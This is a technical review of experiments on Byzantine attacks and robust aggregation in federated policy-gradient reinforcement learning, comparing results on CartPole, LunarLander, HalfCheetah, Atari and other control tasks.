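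The 155 tasks do not include CartPole or LunarLander, which both start each episode from a slightly different state. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added randomness to the same tasks by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at each step. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy still got at least 95 per cent of the way from the lowest possible return to the best. CartPole plausibly belongs with that majority, because a push that straightens the pole should delay its fall even if the agent then acts at random.

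### How many policies solve CartPole

An experiment with no learning gives a direct sign of how easy CartPole is. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) gave small neural networks random weights and tested each over 20 episodes. They tried 10,000 networks of each of three sizes on five standard control tasks.

On CartPole, more than 3 per cent of the simplest networks, which had eight weights, averaged above 195 points out of 200. At that rate, it takes about 33 guesses on average to find a solution, and 100 guesses have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and doubt that it is suitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. They also found that scores rose smoothly from the worst networks to the best, so a method that improves in small steps should rarely get stuck.

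| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best average among the guessed networks |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 200-step version | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

The best averages are for networks without bias terms, which generally did better. On three of the five tasks, none of these guesses reached the score that counts as solving the task. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) describes this kind of analysis as qualitative. It proposes a numerical measure of difficulty and tests that measure against the results of several leading learning algorithms.

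A network with random weights responds to a given state the same way every time, and a lucky one balances the pole, whereas an agent that picks a random action at every step soon drops it. The experiment is therefore little evidence about what random-action attackers send. It does suggest that good policies occupy a large part of the space the team is searching, so there are many points where a distorted average would still give a good policy. The benchmarks use the 500-step version and larger networks, for which the share of random networks that succeed may differ, and Oller and colleagues did not test LunarLander.

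### Crashes and delayed credit in LunarLander

LunarLander lacks several of these protections. In CartPole, a better policy produces longer episodes and larger gradients. In LunarLander, a crashing lander takes some time to fall, and a good landing need not take twenty times as long. The final rewards are also equal in size, −100 for a crash and +100 for coming to rest. A random agent's crash can therefore move the policy about as strongly as an honest agent's landing.

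Discounting may even give the crash more weight than the landing, because the crash comes earlier in the episode. Suppose a random agent crashes at step 80 and an honest one lands at step 300. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fan and colleagues used on this task, the crash counts for 45 points and the landing for 5. With Jordan and colleagues' factor of 0.999, the crash counts for 92 and the landing for 74.

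Credit is also harder to assign. When a craft crashes after dozens of random engine firings, changing one of them would seldom have prevented the crash. The learner attributes the crash to all the actions before it, including the sensible ones. The gap between two actions is then small relative to the level, which is the harmful case in the two-action task.

Here the level is probably negative. The formula for n actions makes the consequence clear. Without a baseline, a random agent pushes the logit of an action that has probability π by

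(Q-value − average Q-value)/n + (average Q-value) · (1/n − π)

If the average Q-value is negative, the second part strengthens every action whose probability is already above an equal share. LunarLander has four actions, so any action that happened to have a probability above one quarter would tend to become more likely. The attack might then harm the team by making the policy too certain too early, rather than by returning it to random choice.

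An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. There are again two actions, random play earns −180 after the good one and −190 after the bad one, and the honest agents' gap is 20. The team learns the good action if p starts above 0.40 and the bad one if it starts below. Without the 100-point crash penalty, random play would earn −80 and −90, and the threshold would fall to 0.30. In a task with very many states, noise in the early gradients could easily push the policy below such a threshold in some of them.

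Random agents also rarely reach the states that matter most, close to the pad and moving slowly, so their experience adds little to learning the end of a landing. They can still make that part worse, because one network controls the craft throughout and a change made for one state affects the others. This is less of a problem in CartPole, because a well-balanced pole looks much the same after 300 steps as it did at the start, where random agents gather their experience.

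### Random actions as exploration

Jordan and colleagues say that noise can help agents explore by trying things the current policy would not, which may be another reason random actions can leave averaging unharmed. They were discussing noise in general, to explain why the large-noise attack needs a high variance, and they did not measure the effect.

In the two-action task with rewards of 1 and 0, the random agent's gradient is 1/(2p) times the honest one, where p is the policy's probability of choosing the good action. If p has fallen to 0.05, a random agent's gradient is 10 times as large as an honest agent's, because the random agent tries the good action far more often. The team of 13 then learns about three times as fast as 13 honest agents would. Once p is close to 1, each random agent contributes only half as much as an honest one.

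The benefit of random actions comes from trying neglected actions and observing the rewards. Large-noise attackers send vectors that contain no information about rewards, so they can help only by moving the policy's parameters to a new region.

Exploration seems a weak explanation for the difference between the two tasks. CartPole gives a reward at every step and has many good policies, so agents need little help finding one. LunarLander agents should gain more from exploration, yet the naive team failed there under random actions. Random play may find too few landings to help, but then exploration would explain only why the naive team withstands random actions on CartPole, not why it fails on LunarLander.

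### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Several parts of this explanation have been measured separately: the brevity of near-random CartPole episodes, the share of guessed networks that solve the task, and the quality of random Q-values on other games. Jordan and colleagues measured the attack's effect on returns and attribute the result to CartPole's simplicity, but they did not test a mechanism. Neither they nor Fan and colleagues report the direction or length of the random agents' gradients. How these factors would produce the result is therefore conjecture, including the role of the baseline. A good explanation also has to allow for the opposite result from Fan and colleagues, whose averaging teams failed to learn under random actions in the same CartPole task.

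Each explanation predicts something different:

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes produce small gradients | Lengthen the random agents' gradients to match the honest average | Averaging now fails on CartPole |
| Random play ranks actions correctly | Give each random agent its own batch average as a baseline, and record the angle between its gradient and the honest mean | The angle is usually below 90° on CartPole, but not on LunarLander |
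| The level of reward decides | Change the baseline for all agents | Attacked teams do much better or worse, while clean teams reach similar returns |
| CartPole hides the damage | Test the trained policies on much longer episodes | The naive team drops the pole sooner than the robust team |
| Random actions help exploration | Replace the random agents with agents that send zeros | The team learns more slowly, above all when it starts from a bad policy |

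Adding a constant to every reward would be a poor substitute for changing the baseline. Episode length on CartPole and LunarLander depends on the policy, so a bonus per step would also change which behaviour is best. Reducing the crash penalty on LunarLander would show whether the penalty causes the failure only if the honest agents could still learn to land with the smaller penalty.

Recording how evenly the policy spreads its probability over LunarLander's four actions would also help. At the same return, an attacked team should be more certain than a clean one if the level is negative, and less certain if it is positive. These experiments would need little programming or computing time, because Jordan and colleagues have published their code, and each of their experiments took less than 5 hours for CartPole and less than 15 hours for LunarLander on a four-core processor without a graphics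 card.

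## Experiments with fixed attacks on easy and hard tasks

Jordan and colleagues trained teams of 13 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, on CartPole and LunarLander. The Byzantine agents used random actions, large noise or the cancelling attack. The robust learner was DecByzPG, their method that works without a server. The naive learner was the same algorithm with plain averaging and no agreement procedure. They also compared DecByzPG with a lone learner.

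All three learners build on PAGE-PG, an existing algorithm that needs fewer episodes because it reuses its previous gradient estimate. In about one round in five, chosen at random, each agent plays a large batch of episodes and estimates the gradient from scratch. In the other rounds, it plays a small batch, estimates how much the gradient has changed, and adds that change to the previous estimate. The large and small batches were apparently 50 and 4 episodes on CartPole, and 96 and 32 on LunarLander.

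### The easier task needed the stronger attack

Without attackers, larger teams learned faster on both tasks, so cooperation had a benefit that an attack could destroy.

On CartPole, the easier task, large noise and the cancelling attack were highly effective against the naive team, but random actions had almost no effect. On LunarLander, random actions were enough to make the naive team fail. The robust learner could therefore show an advantage on CartPole only under the stronger attacks.

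Under every attack on both tasks, the robust team did nearly as well as the naive team did without attackers, so separation roughly equalled the naive team's degradation. Both separation and degradation were close to zero for random actions on CartPole, although DecByzPG had a clear advantage on the same task under the cancelling attack. The robust team also beat the lone learner in every case, so honest agents gained by joining it even with attackers present.

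The strength of the noise attack is hard to judge, because Jordan and colleagues don't give the variance they used.

In an appendix, they repeated the experiments with a server and again found that random actions barely affected averaging on CartPole but broke it on LunarLander. (They name the lone learner as the method that broke, but must mean the averaging team, since a lone learner has no attackers.) The server uses the other agents only in large-batch rounds, so attackers send bad messages about a fifth as often. But the server starts each small-batch round from its previous estimate, which weakens this protection because an error from one bad average persists until the next large batch.

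### The 2021 experiments on three tasks

Three years earlier, Fan and colleagues had tested teams of 10 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah. Apart from attacks aimed at their own filter, they used random vectors, random actions and sign-flips with a factor of −2.5. Their robust learner was FedPG-BR, which combines the distance filter with a method for reusing gradient estimates. For naive learners, they adapted GPOMDP, a plain policy-gradient method, and SVRPG, which reuses each large-batch estimate for three steps.

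Every experiment had 10 runs, and all the methods used the same random seeds and starting policies. On HalfCheetah, both naive teams did worse under every attack than a lone learner using the same algorithm. Random actions stopped the naive teams from learning at all. The robust team performed about as well as it did without attackers and clearly beat a lone learner using its algorithm.

It may seem odd that random actions did the most damage on HalfCheetah, when the sign-flip attack was strong enough to turn the average slightly backwards. A likely reason is the type of policy. In CartPole and LunarLander, the policy gives a probability to each of a few actions, and no single action can change the logarithm of its own probability by more than 1 per unit of its logit. In HalfCheetah, the policy draws each torque from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the corresponding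 rate for a torque a is

(a − μ)/s²

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation s, the rate at which an action's log-probability changes with μ has no fixed upper limit. If a trained policy has μ = 0 and s = 0.1, its own torques give a typical rate of 10, but torques drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 give about 58. A random-action agent could then send much longer gradients than an honest one, which would hurt averaging but also make the agent easier for a distance filter to catch. This is an inference, because Fan and colleagues did not report gradient lengths.

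On LunarLander, random actions and sign-flips both stopped the naive teams from learning, and under random vectors the teams performed worse than a lone learner. The two research groups therefore agree that averaging fails under random actions on this task.

The evidence for degradation is less direct than in the later study, because Fan and colleagues compare the attacked naive teams with lone learners and describe no clean run in which 10 agents average their gradients with GPOMDP or SVRPG. If a clean team does at least as well as a lone learner, the attack lowers the team's performance by at least the gap between the lone learner and the attacked team.

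The separation in this study also comes partly from differences unrelated to the filter. FedPG-BR takes a random number of steps from each large-batch estimate, about four on average on CartPole, while SVRPG takes three and GPOMDP takes one. With a single agent, FedPG-BR and SVRPG performed similarly and both beat GPOMDP, so SVRPG is the fairer comparison.

### Opposite results on CartPole

Fan and colleagues (2021) report the same failures on CartPole as on LunarLander, with both averaging methods "unable to converge at all" under random actions. Jordan and colleagues (2024) found that the same attack "barely shows any effect" on averaging on CartPole. Random actions also did more harm than random vectors in the 2021 study, but much less than large noise in the 2024 study, where large noise was highly effective. Neither group states the variance of its noise, so this difference may partly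 reflect a stronger noise attack in the later study.

The two papers have an author in common, Flint Xiaofeng Fan, and the later one takes some of its settings from the earlier one. Both groups used policies with two hidden layers of 16 units, a discount factor of 0.999, episodes of up to 500 steps, the Adam optimiser and 10 runs. The later paper limits its finding to "our setting" but does not discuss the earlier result. Several other settings differed or are unknown:

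| CartPole experiments | Fan and colleagues, 2021 | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive algorithms | GPOMDP and SVRPG | PAGE-PG with averaging |
| Communication | Through a server | Without a server, and with one in the appendix |
| Byzantine agents | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Adam step size | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Episodes per batch | 16, with smaller batches of 4 for SVRPG | Apparently 50 or 4 |
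| Baseline subtracted from returns | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training budget | 5,000 episodes | Not listed among the settings |
| Performance measure | Shared policy's mean return over 10 test episodes | Honest agents' average return |
| Averaging under random actions | Failed to learn | Almost unaffected |

The presence of a server does not explain the conflict, because averaging also withstood random actions in the repeat experiment that used a server. The performance measure probably does not explain it either. Neither group counts the attackers' own poor returns, so a team with a good policy should score well on either measure.

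Step size and training budget could matter more. In 5,000 episodes, GPOMDP with batches of 16 makes about 312 updates. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the step size in each update, so the total movement would be at most about 0.3. If the batch sizes above are right, PAGE-PG uses an average of 13.2 episodes per agent per round, so it would make about 379 updates in the same number of episodes. It could then move a parameter by about 1.9, six times as far. An attack that slowed both teams equally might therefore look like complete failure in the earlier experiment and a short delay in the later one. But lone learners with the smaller step size did better than the attacked teams, so step size cannot fully explain the failure.

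The corrupted fraction differs only modestly, with 2.3 honest agents per attacker in 2021 and 3.3 in 2024. In the two-action task, a change of this size barely moved the point where the policy settled. A real team could be more sensitive, particularly if a small early error starts a cycle of worse policies and shorter episodes.

Averaging gradients over 50 episodes instead of 16 cuts an agent's noise variance by about two-thirds, and the later method keeps this benefit in its small-batch rounds by reusing gradient estimates. Reuse alone is not enough, since SVRPG also does this and failed. Averaging also does not remove a consistent push in the wrong direction, however many episodes each agent plays.

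The baseline is the hardest of these differences to assess. Two programs could both implement a "random actions" attack and still send quite different gradients if only one subtracts a baseline.

The two groups' results may differ less than their wording suggests. Both groups plot learning curves and describe them in a sentence or two, without tabulating final returns. Fan and colleagues describe the failures on CartPole and LunarLander in a single sentence, although the failure may have been worse on one task than on the other.

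### A third set of CartPole runs

Ganesh and colleagues also tested random-action attacks on CartPole in 2024, with 10 agents, 3 of them attackers. Their robust method, Res-NHARPG, works with any of six robust aggregators, including Krum, the geometric median and minimum-diameter averaging. They compared it with an ordinary policy gradient and with N-HARPG, both of which use plain averaging. N-HARPG is the algorithm underlying Res-NHARPG and smooths the gradient over many rounds.

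With random actions as the attack and the corrupted fraction held at 30 per cent, N-HARPG was more resilient than the ordinary policy gradient, though both averaged the agents' messages. This makes it more plausible that the choice of base algorithm contributes to the conflict between the other two studies. It also suggests that noise causes part of the damage, since N-HARPG's smoothing reduces noise but cannot remove a constant bias.

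The evidence is still limited. N-HARPG beat the ordinary policy gradient under every attack, but Ganesh and colleagues describe no clean runs of either averaging learner on CartPole, so N-HARPG may simply be a better learner with or without an attack. They ran each method five times and plotted the returns without tabulating them, so it is unclear from their description whether N-HARPG reached the 500-step cap under random actions. All six versions of the robust method reached it within 1,000 episodes.

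Their other task, InvertedPendulum, also involves balancing a pole on a cart, but the agent chooses a continuous force and the maximum return is 1,000. They think both averaging learners are likely to fail on this task, particularly under sign-flips. All six aggregators did better than averaging, but only minimum-diameter averaging reached the maximum return under every attack.

Ganesh and colleagues also observe that random actions are harder for the aggregators to handle than the other attacks. The aggregators can only look for unusual gradients, and random-action agents do not alter their gradients directly. A random-action attack can therefore produce little separation between robust and naive learners, either because averaging survives it or because the robust learner fails to filter it out. The amount by which the naive team's performance degrades distinguishes the two cases.

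### Runs that could resolve the conflict

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Jordan and colleagues report runs under attack that change these settings one at a time, so the remaining explanations are untested. Both groups have released their code, and Fan and colleagues' program lets a user choose the task, method, attack, number of agents and number of Byzantine agents from the command line.

A useful starting point would be the 2021 SVRPG team under random actions, with these changes made separately:

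- 13 agents instead of 10, still with 3 attackers
- a step size of 0.005 instead of 0.001
- batches of 50 episodes instead of 16
- a much longer training budget
- an explicit choice of baseline, first zero and then each agent's own average return

Each version also needs a clean team, because a larger step or batch could change performance without any attack. If no single change restores the naive team's performance, running PAGE-PG with the 2021 settings and SVRPG with the 2024 settings would show whether the algorithm or the combination of settings matters.

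The running time would be manageable. Fan and colleagues report that one CartPole run of their robust method took 2.5 hours on average on a 14-core machine. At that speed, 10 runs of one version would take 25 hours, although larger batches with a fixed number of rounds, or longer training, would take more.

### The same noise attack on harder control tasks

Ganesh and colleagues tested random-noise, random-action and sign-flip attacks on CartPole and InvertedPendulum. They also tested the random-noise attack on four more demanding simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Inverted Double Pendulum. In this attack, the attackers added random noise to their real gradients, so some of the useful signal survived. In the large-noise attack, by contrast, attackers replace their gradients entirely.

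With minimum-diameter averaging, the robust learner beat both averaging learners on all four tasks. Its best score on Inverted Double Pendulum was above 9,000, while the averaging learners stayed below 500. These are peak scores, which favour a method whose performance fluctuates. All the learners on a task also shared one set of lightly tuned hyperparameters. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by a small difference in learning speed.

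They also tested Fed-ADMM, another federated method without protection against faulty agents, under the same kind of noise. The difference from the robust learner varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Fed-ADMM under noise | Robust learner under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 350 | Consistently above 400 |
| Walker | Below 300 | About 1,000 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 90 | Above 4,000 |

On Hopper, the unprotected method, Fed-ADMM, reached most of the robust learner's return, but on Inverted Double Pendulum it reached about 2 per cent. A benchmark that used only Hopper would have made protection look much less valuable. However, Fed-ADMM and the robust learner are different algorithms, and these comparisons include no Fed-ADMM runs without an attack, so some of each gap may have existed before the attack.

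### Wrong actions in Pong and Breakout

The oldest of these experiments varied the strength of the attack but included no robust learner. Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, trained 16 agents together on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The faulty agents sometimes took the opposite of the action the policy chose. This error is more systematic than acting at random, because a random action is sometimes right.

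The agents used A2C, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good the current situation is. Every five steps, the system pooled the agents' experience and updated both networks. Training lasted 10 million steps.

Zhao and colleagues give the amount of corruption as a percentage of one agent's actions, and add the percentages when several agents are faulty. Two agents with 5 per cent wrong actions each therefore count as 10 per cent. Dividing by 16 gives the share of the whole team's actions:

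| Reported percentage | Share of all actions | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.16% | Not described | Acceptable, but unstable |
| 5% | 0.31% | Similar to the clean run | Not described separately |
| 10% | 0.63% | Learned, with slight instability | Failed |
| 20% | 1.25% | Failed | Not described |
| 100% | 6.25% | Failed | Not described |

The naive learner failed in both games, but it failed under a weaker attack in Breakout than in Pong. With 10 per cent wrong actions, it would perform almost normally in Pong but fail in Breakout. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the total share of wrong actions matters more than how many agents commit them or how the errors are spread over time.

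The failures are surprising given how few actions were wrong. If a faulty agent in the two-action task always does the opposite of what it intended, but credits the reward to the intended action, its expected gradient is exactly the honest gradient with the sign reversed. With one such agent among 16, the average gradient would still be 14/16, or 87.5 per cent, of the honest gradient. That should do almost no harm, yet one agent that was always wrong stopped all progress in Pong.

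The cause may be something missing from the small task. Wrong actions also give the critic misleading experience, and one wrong move at a critical moment can lose a point that many good moves had set up. Zhao and colleagues did not test these possibilities. They also do not mention repeating the runs with different random seeds, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Their conclusion describes an experiment with robotic arms instead of the Atari games, which is a reason to treat the write-up with some caution.

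The later studies by Fan and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues, and Ganesh and colleagues added robust learners but switched to control tasks. They confirm that the damage from bad actions depends on the task, but they do not show whether a robust aggregator would have protected the teams in Pong or Breakout.

### False messages when agents have different goals

Cao and Lai's *MMPG* (University of California, Davis, undated, newest reference from 2022) tested a higher fraction of corrupted agents on a different kind of task. In cooperative navigation, five agents share a space and each has its own landmark to reach. Two of the five were attackers, which sent the negative of their gradients in one experiment and random values in the other.

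The naive learner, GPOMDP with the agents' gradients added together, failed under both attacks. The robust learner took the geometric median of the gradients instead and achieved a higher average reward. Both attacks were therefore strong enough to separate the two learners.

Sign-flips with a factor of −1 might not have been strong enough if all the agents had shared one goal. If three honest agents each send the gradient g and two attackers each send −g, the average is 0.2g. This still points in the right direction, but Cao and Lai describe plain gradient steps, which shrink with the gradient, so learning would be five times slower than in a team without attackers.

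When the agents have different landmarks, the three honest gradients in the sum push the policy towards getting the honest agents to their landmarks, while the two reversed gradients push it towards keeping the attackers away from theirs. The reported reward is an average over all five agents, so it could remain low even if the honest agents were making progress. Cao and Lai do not report separate rewards for the honest agents or describe a run without attackers, either of which would help show whether the naive team learned the wrong behaviour or just learned slowly.

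## Experiments with attacks designed against the defence

Agents that flip signs or act at random ignore how the server combines their messages. An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence, and its messages can be small enough to pass for honest ones. Such attacks test a robust learner harder, but they may do little harm to a naive one. In one recent set of LunarLander experiments, plain averaging did better than every robust rule tested against an attack designed to pass as ordinary under any defence.

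### Attackers who know the filter

Fan and colleagues designed an attack on their own method, FedPG-BR, again with 3 Byzantine agents out of 10. The attackers know the filter's rules but not the honest agents' gradients. They estimate the true gradient and its usual spread from gradients they compute honestly themselves, then all send a vector shifted from that estimate by as much as the filter should tolerate. On CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, the attacked team did only slightly worse than 10 honest agents and much better than an agent learning alone.

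A rough calculation suggests why the damage was small. If an honest agent's gradient is typically a distance s from the true one, then with hundreds of parameters, two such gradients are about 1.4s apart. From that distance, the attackers would calculate a shift of about 2.1s. If the filter kept all three attackers, they would move the average of 10 messages by about 0.64s. This is less than the error of s that a lone learner makes in every round, although the learner's errors partly cancel over time and the attackers' push may not.

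If a defence's filter keeps every message, it returns the plain average, as a naive learner would. Attackers who get past the filter therefore do the same damage to both learners, and the attack doesn't separate them. Fan and colleagues compared the attacked team only with FedPG-BR's own clean and single-agent runs. Their result shows that FedPG-BR degraded little under attack, but not that averaging would have done any worse.

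It is also uncertain how well the attackers evaded the filter. Fan and colleagues write the shift as a single number added to a vector, which doesn't specify the shift's direction. If their program added that number to every coordinate, the shift for the CartPole policy, which has nearly 400 parameters, would have a length about 20 times that number, and the filter would probably catch it.

Fan and colleagues also tested FedPG-BR against the variance attack, which Baruch and colleagues had developed for supervised learning. The attackers don't need to know the defence. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of the agents' gradients, then shift the mean as far as they can while staying within the normal variation. FedPG-BR's performance barely changed on any of the three tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the method's control over the noise in its gradients, since the attack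 relies on that noise to avoid detection.

However, the attack was very mild. The attackers shifted their messages by 0.18 standard deviations, which moves an average of 10 messages by 0.054. The noise in a clean average of 10 is about 0.32 standard deviations, six times as much. Small shifts can add up over many rounds, but a team that averaged its messages might well have survived this attack too, and Fan and colleagues did not test one.

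### False rewards from CartPole to HalfCheetah

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who change only the rewards that a corrupted agent learns from. The attacker sees that agent's episodes and the shared policy, but not the other agents' data or the rules of the task. A budget, set to 1 in most of the experiments, limits the distance between the vectors of true and false rewards. With that budget, an attacker who spread the changes evenly over a 300-step CartPole episode, the longest allowed in training, could change each reward by only about 0.06.

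The server took a plain average of the agents' policies instead of their gradients. Each agent trained alone for 50 steps before every round, which gives a small bias time to grow.

With a basic policy-gradient method, one attacker could spoil the learning of a team of three or four. The damage was very clear on CartPole and less so on InvertedPendulum. Ma and colleagues show only the largest team that the attacker poisoned on each task, so the results show that the attack can work at that size but not how often it does. On CartPole, the same share of attackers was enough to poison the team as it grew from 4 agents to 100. With a budget of 100, a single attacker could poison a team of 100.

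The comparison with random changes shows most clearly how much the attacker gains from knowledge. The random attack subtracts a random amount between 0 and 1 from the rewards, which by the published formula gives a distance of about 10 over 300 steps, ten times the informed attack's budget. The informed attack still did at least as much harm, and usually much more. When the agents used PPO, random changes did very little harm, while the informed attack did more than it had with the basic method. Ma and colleagues think PPO's less noisy updates help both the honest agents and the attacker.

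They also tried a defence for teams of two in which one agent is an attacker. Since the server can't identify the honest agent from messages alone, it tests each policy for 10 episodes and weights it by its share of the total return. This often protected the team, but the team still learned less well than one without an attacker, and it remained vulnerable on HalfCheetah.

The weights may be part of the problem. Returns on HalfCheetah can be negative early in training. If two policies score −100 and −300, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse policy gets three times the weight of the better one. With scores of 100 and −50, the weights would be 2 and −1. Ma and colleagues do not discuss this case.

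These experiments show that informed reward changes can lower a naive learner's performance on both easy and hard tasks, which leaves room for a robust learner to do better. A later version of the work, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024), added robust federated methods to the comparison and again found that the attack consistently lowered performance.

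### Turning the update in another direction

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong argue that earlier adaptive attacks concentrated on the wrong quantity. Those attacks try to move the combined update as far as possible, but a longer update in the same direction may still improve the policy. Their own Normalized attack tries to change its direction. If A is the combined update without the attack and A′ the update with it, the attackers try to maximise

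‖ A/‖A‖ − A′/‖A′‖ ‖

This is 0 when the two updates point the same way, about 1.41 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite.

The attackers must know the server's rule, because they choose their messages by working out how the server would respond. In the main experiments they also know every agent's update. Fang, Wang and Gong used 30 agents, 9 of them malicious, on CartPole, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum.

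On CartPole, the Normalized attack cut FedPG-BR's return from 500 to 101.4. When the attackers knew only their own updates and the server's rule, FedPG-BR still scored 242.6, so seeing the honest agents' updates let them lower the return by another 141 points. On LunarLander, the coordinate-wise median's return fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The Normalized attack was the only one of the study's five attacks that seriously harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks.

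In the 2021 experiments, FedPG-BR withstood attackers who knew its filter, but those attackers used a single shift fixed in advance. The Normalized attackers used their knowledge of the rule to search for damaging messages.

Simple attacks can also break a robust rule. The trimmed mean scored 152.7 out of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum under random actions. Ganesh and colleagues likewise found random actions hard for aggregators to handle.

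Fang, Wang and Gong defend against attacks with an ensemble. The server divides the agents into five groups by their ID numbers, and each group trains its own policy with a rule such as FedPG-BR. During testing, the five policies vote on each discrete action; for continuous actions, the server takes the geometric median of their proposals. Under the Normalized attack, FedPG-BR inside the ensemble scored 500 on CartPole. The trimmed mean reached 1,000 on InvertedPendulum under random actions.

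The proof behind the ensemble covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. One attacker can corrupt at most one group, so if all five policies would vote for the same action, two attackers cannot change the result, but nine can. If nine attackers were assigned at random to five groups of six, only about 9 per cent of groups would contain no attacker, while about 24 per cent would contain three or more, which is too many for a robust rule to handle. In a typical split, the robust rule would have to protect most of the groups, and the vote would compensate for one group where the rule failed.

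The ensemble does not protect plain averaging, because most groups contain at least one attacker and averaging has no defence inside a group. Fang, Wang and Gong report that averaging stays vulnerable even in the ensemble, but they show its returns only in bar charts, without exact numbers. The robust ensemble therefore separates from averaging on CartPole, but the text doesn't state by how much. Without the ensemble, FedPG-BR's return is 101.4, so it can beat averaging by at most 101.4, since CartPole returns are never negative.

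### Interfering at selected steps

Zheng and Chen asked whether it matters when an attacker interferes during an episode. Their attackers know less than those in the Normalized attack, because they see only their own episodes and past updates, not the server's rule or the other agents' messages. At steps where the policy is almost undecided, they nudge it towards a fixed action. They then scale the message to the length of their honest update and keep every coordinate close to the recent average of their own honest updates. These limits make the messages look ordinary, although the attack is not tailored to any one defence.

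The experiments had 30 agents, 10 of them compromised, and three runs with different seeds per setting. In a pilot on LunarLander with FedPG-BR, only the choice of steps changed:

| Steps with interference | Degradation in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | −4.28, 36.65, 49.78 | 36.65 |
| Random 15% | −15.89, 50.01, 273.79 | 50.01 |
| Random 5.7% | 91.99 (one run only) | 91.99 |
| Selected 5.7% | 148.17, 137.48, 370.59 | 148.17 |

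The attackers did more harm when they interfered less often. A likely reason is that they always scale their messages to the same length, so interfering at more steps doesn't make the push larger but spreads it over situations where the policy is hard to change.

Interfering at selected steps did more harm than interfering at every step in all three runs, but its advantage over interfering at random steps is less certain. In a fuller comparison, Zheng and Chen let the attackers interfere at random steps, 7.2 per cent of the total on average, and degradation in the three runs was 197.86, 59.25 and 90.64. In the first run, random steps did more harm than selected ones. The pilot's single random-step run used the same seed setting as that run and almost the same attack, but degradation was 91.99, about 106 points lower. Chance alone may therefore explain a difference as large as that between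 91.99 and 148.17.

The selected-step results match Zheng and Chen's results for FedPG-BR in a five-group ensemble, so the voting defence did not stop this attack. They placed two attackers in every group of six, and attackers in different groups favoured different actions. In one run, the share of decisions with a tie for first place rose from 7.9 to 38.0 per cent.

For example, in one episode, at step 27, with the craft descending, two policies voted to fire the main engine, two voted to do nothing and one voted for a side engine. The tie-break selected doing nothing, and the craft lost time it needed for braking. It later tipped over and crashed, with a return of −207.28, compared with 213.42 for the corresponding clean episode.

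Zheng and Chen then tried two defences that track each agent's behaviour over many rounds. One compared the direction of each update with the group's median and rejected about a third of the malicious updates, but median degradation was still 89.61. The other accumulated evidence against each agent and caught about 98 per cent of the malicious updates, which reduced median degradation to 38.20. But it also rejected 23 to 32 per cent of honest updates, and the team's clean return fell to 88.6 per cent of its usual level.

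### When plain averaging came out ahead

Zheng and Chen also tested the attack without an ensemble. Their third task, Acrobot, is a two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line. It costs one point per step, so returns lie between −500 and 0. The table gives mean degradation over three runs:

| Rule, without an ensemble | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.63 | 351.17 | −57.19 |
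| FedPG-BR | 114.27 | 70.63 | 288.01 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.80 | 284.87 | 434.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.87 | 312.97 | 193.38 |

On CartPole and LunarLander, plain averaging lost less than any of the robust rules. On Acrobot it lost the most. Degradation alone doesn't show which learner did better, however. For LunarLander, Zheng and Chen give the returns of every run, and these are the means:

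| Rule on LunarLander | No ensemble, clean → attacked | Ensemble, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 205.3 → 262.5 | 220.8 → 140.9 |
| FedPG-BR | 209.4 → −78.6 | 228.6 → 9.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 223.5 → −210.8 | 205.6 → 29.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 247.1 → 53.8 | 214.2 → 40.2 |

Averaging won on LunarLander. Without an ensemble, the separation between FedPG-BR and averaging was −341 points, ranging from −314 to −384 across the three runs. With an ensemble, averaging had the highest attacked return in every run. Three runs are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a difference this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

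Degradation can be a misleading measure of robustness. The ensemble reduced the trimmed mean's degradation from 193 to 174 points, but attacked return also fell, from 53.8 to 40.2. Degradation shrank because clean return fell by more than attacked return did.

For CartPole, Zheng and Chen plot the returns but tabulate only the degradation. FedPG-BR's mean degradation was 114.27 and returns cannot exceed 500, so its mean return under attack was at most 385.7. Averaging had a higher return under attack if its clean mean was above about 387, which is likely because the task is easy but does not follow from the table. FedPG-BR's mean degradation could also come from one bad run. In the corresponding ensemble experiment, degradation averaged 110.63, but the individual runs gave 139.5, 0 and 192.4.

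The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion on Acrobot. Averaging ended at −351 or lower, because its clean return cannot have been above zero. FedPG-BR must have finished with a higher return unless its own clean return was below about −280, far below the −100 that counts as solving the task.

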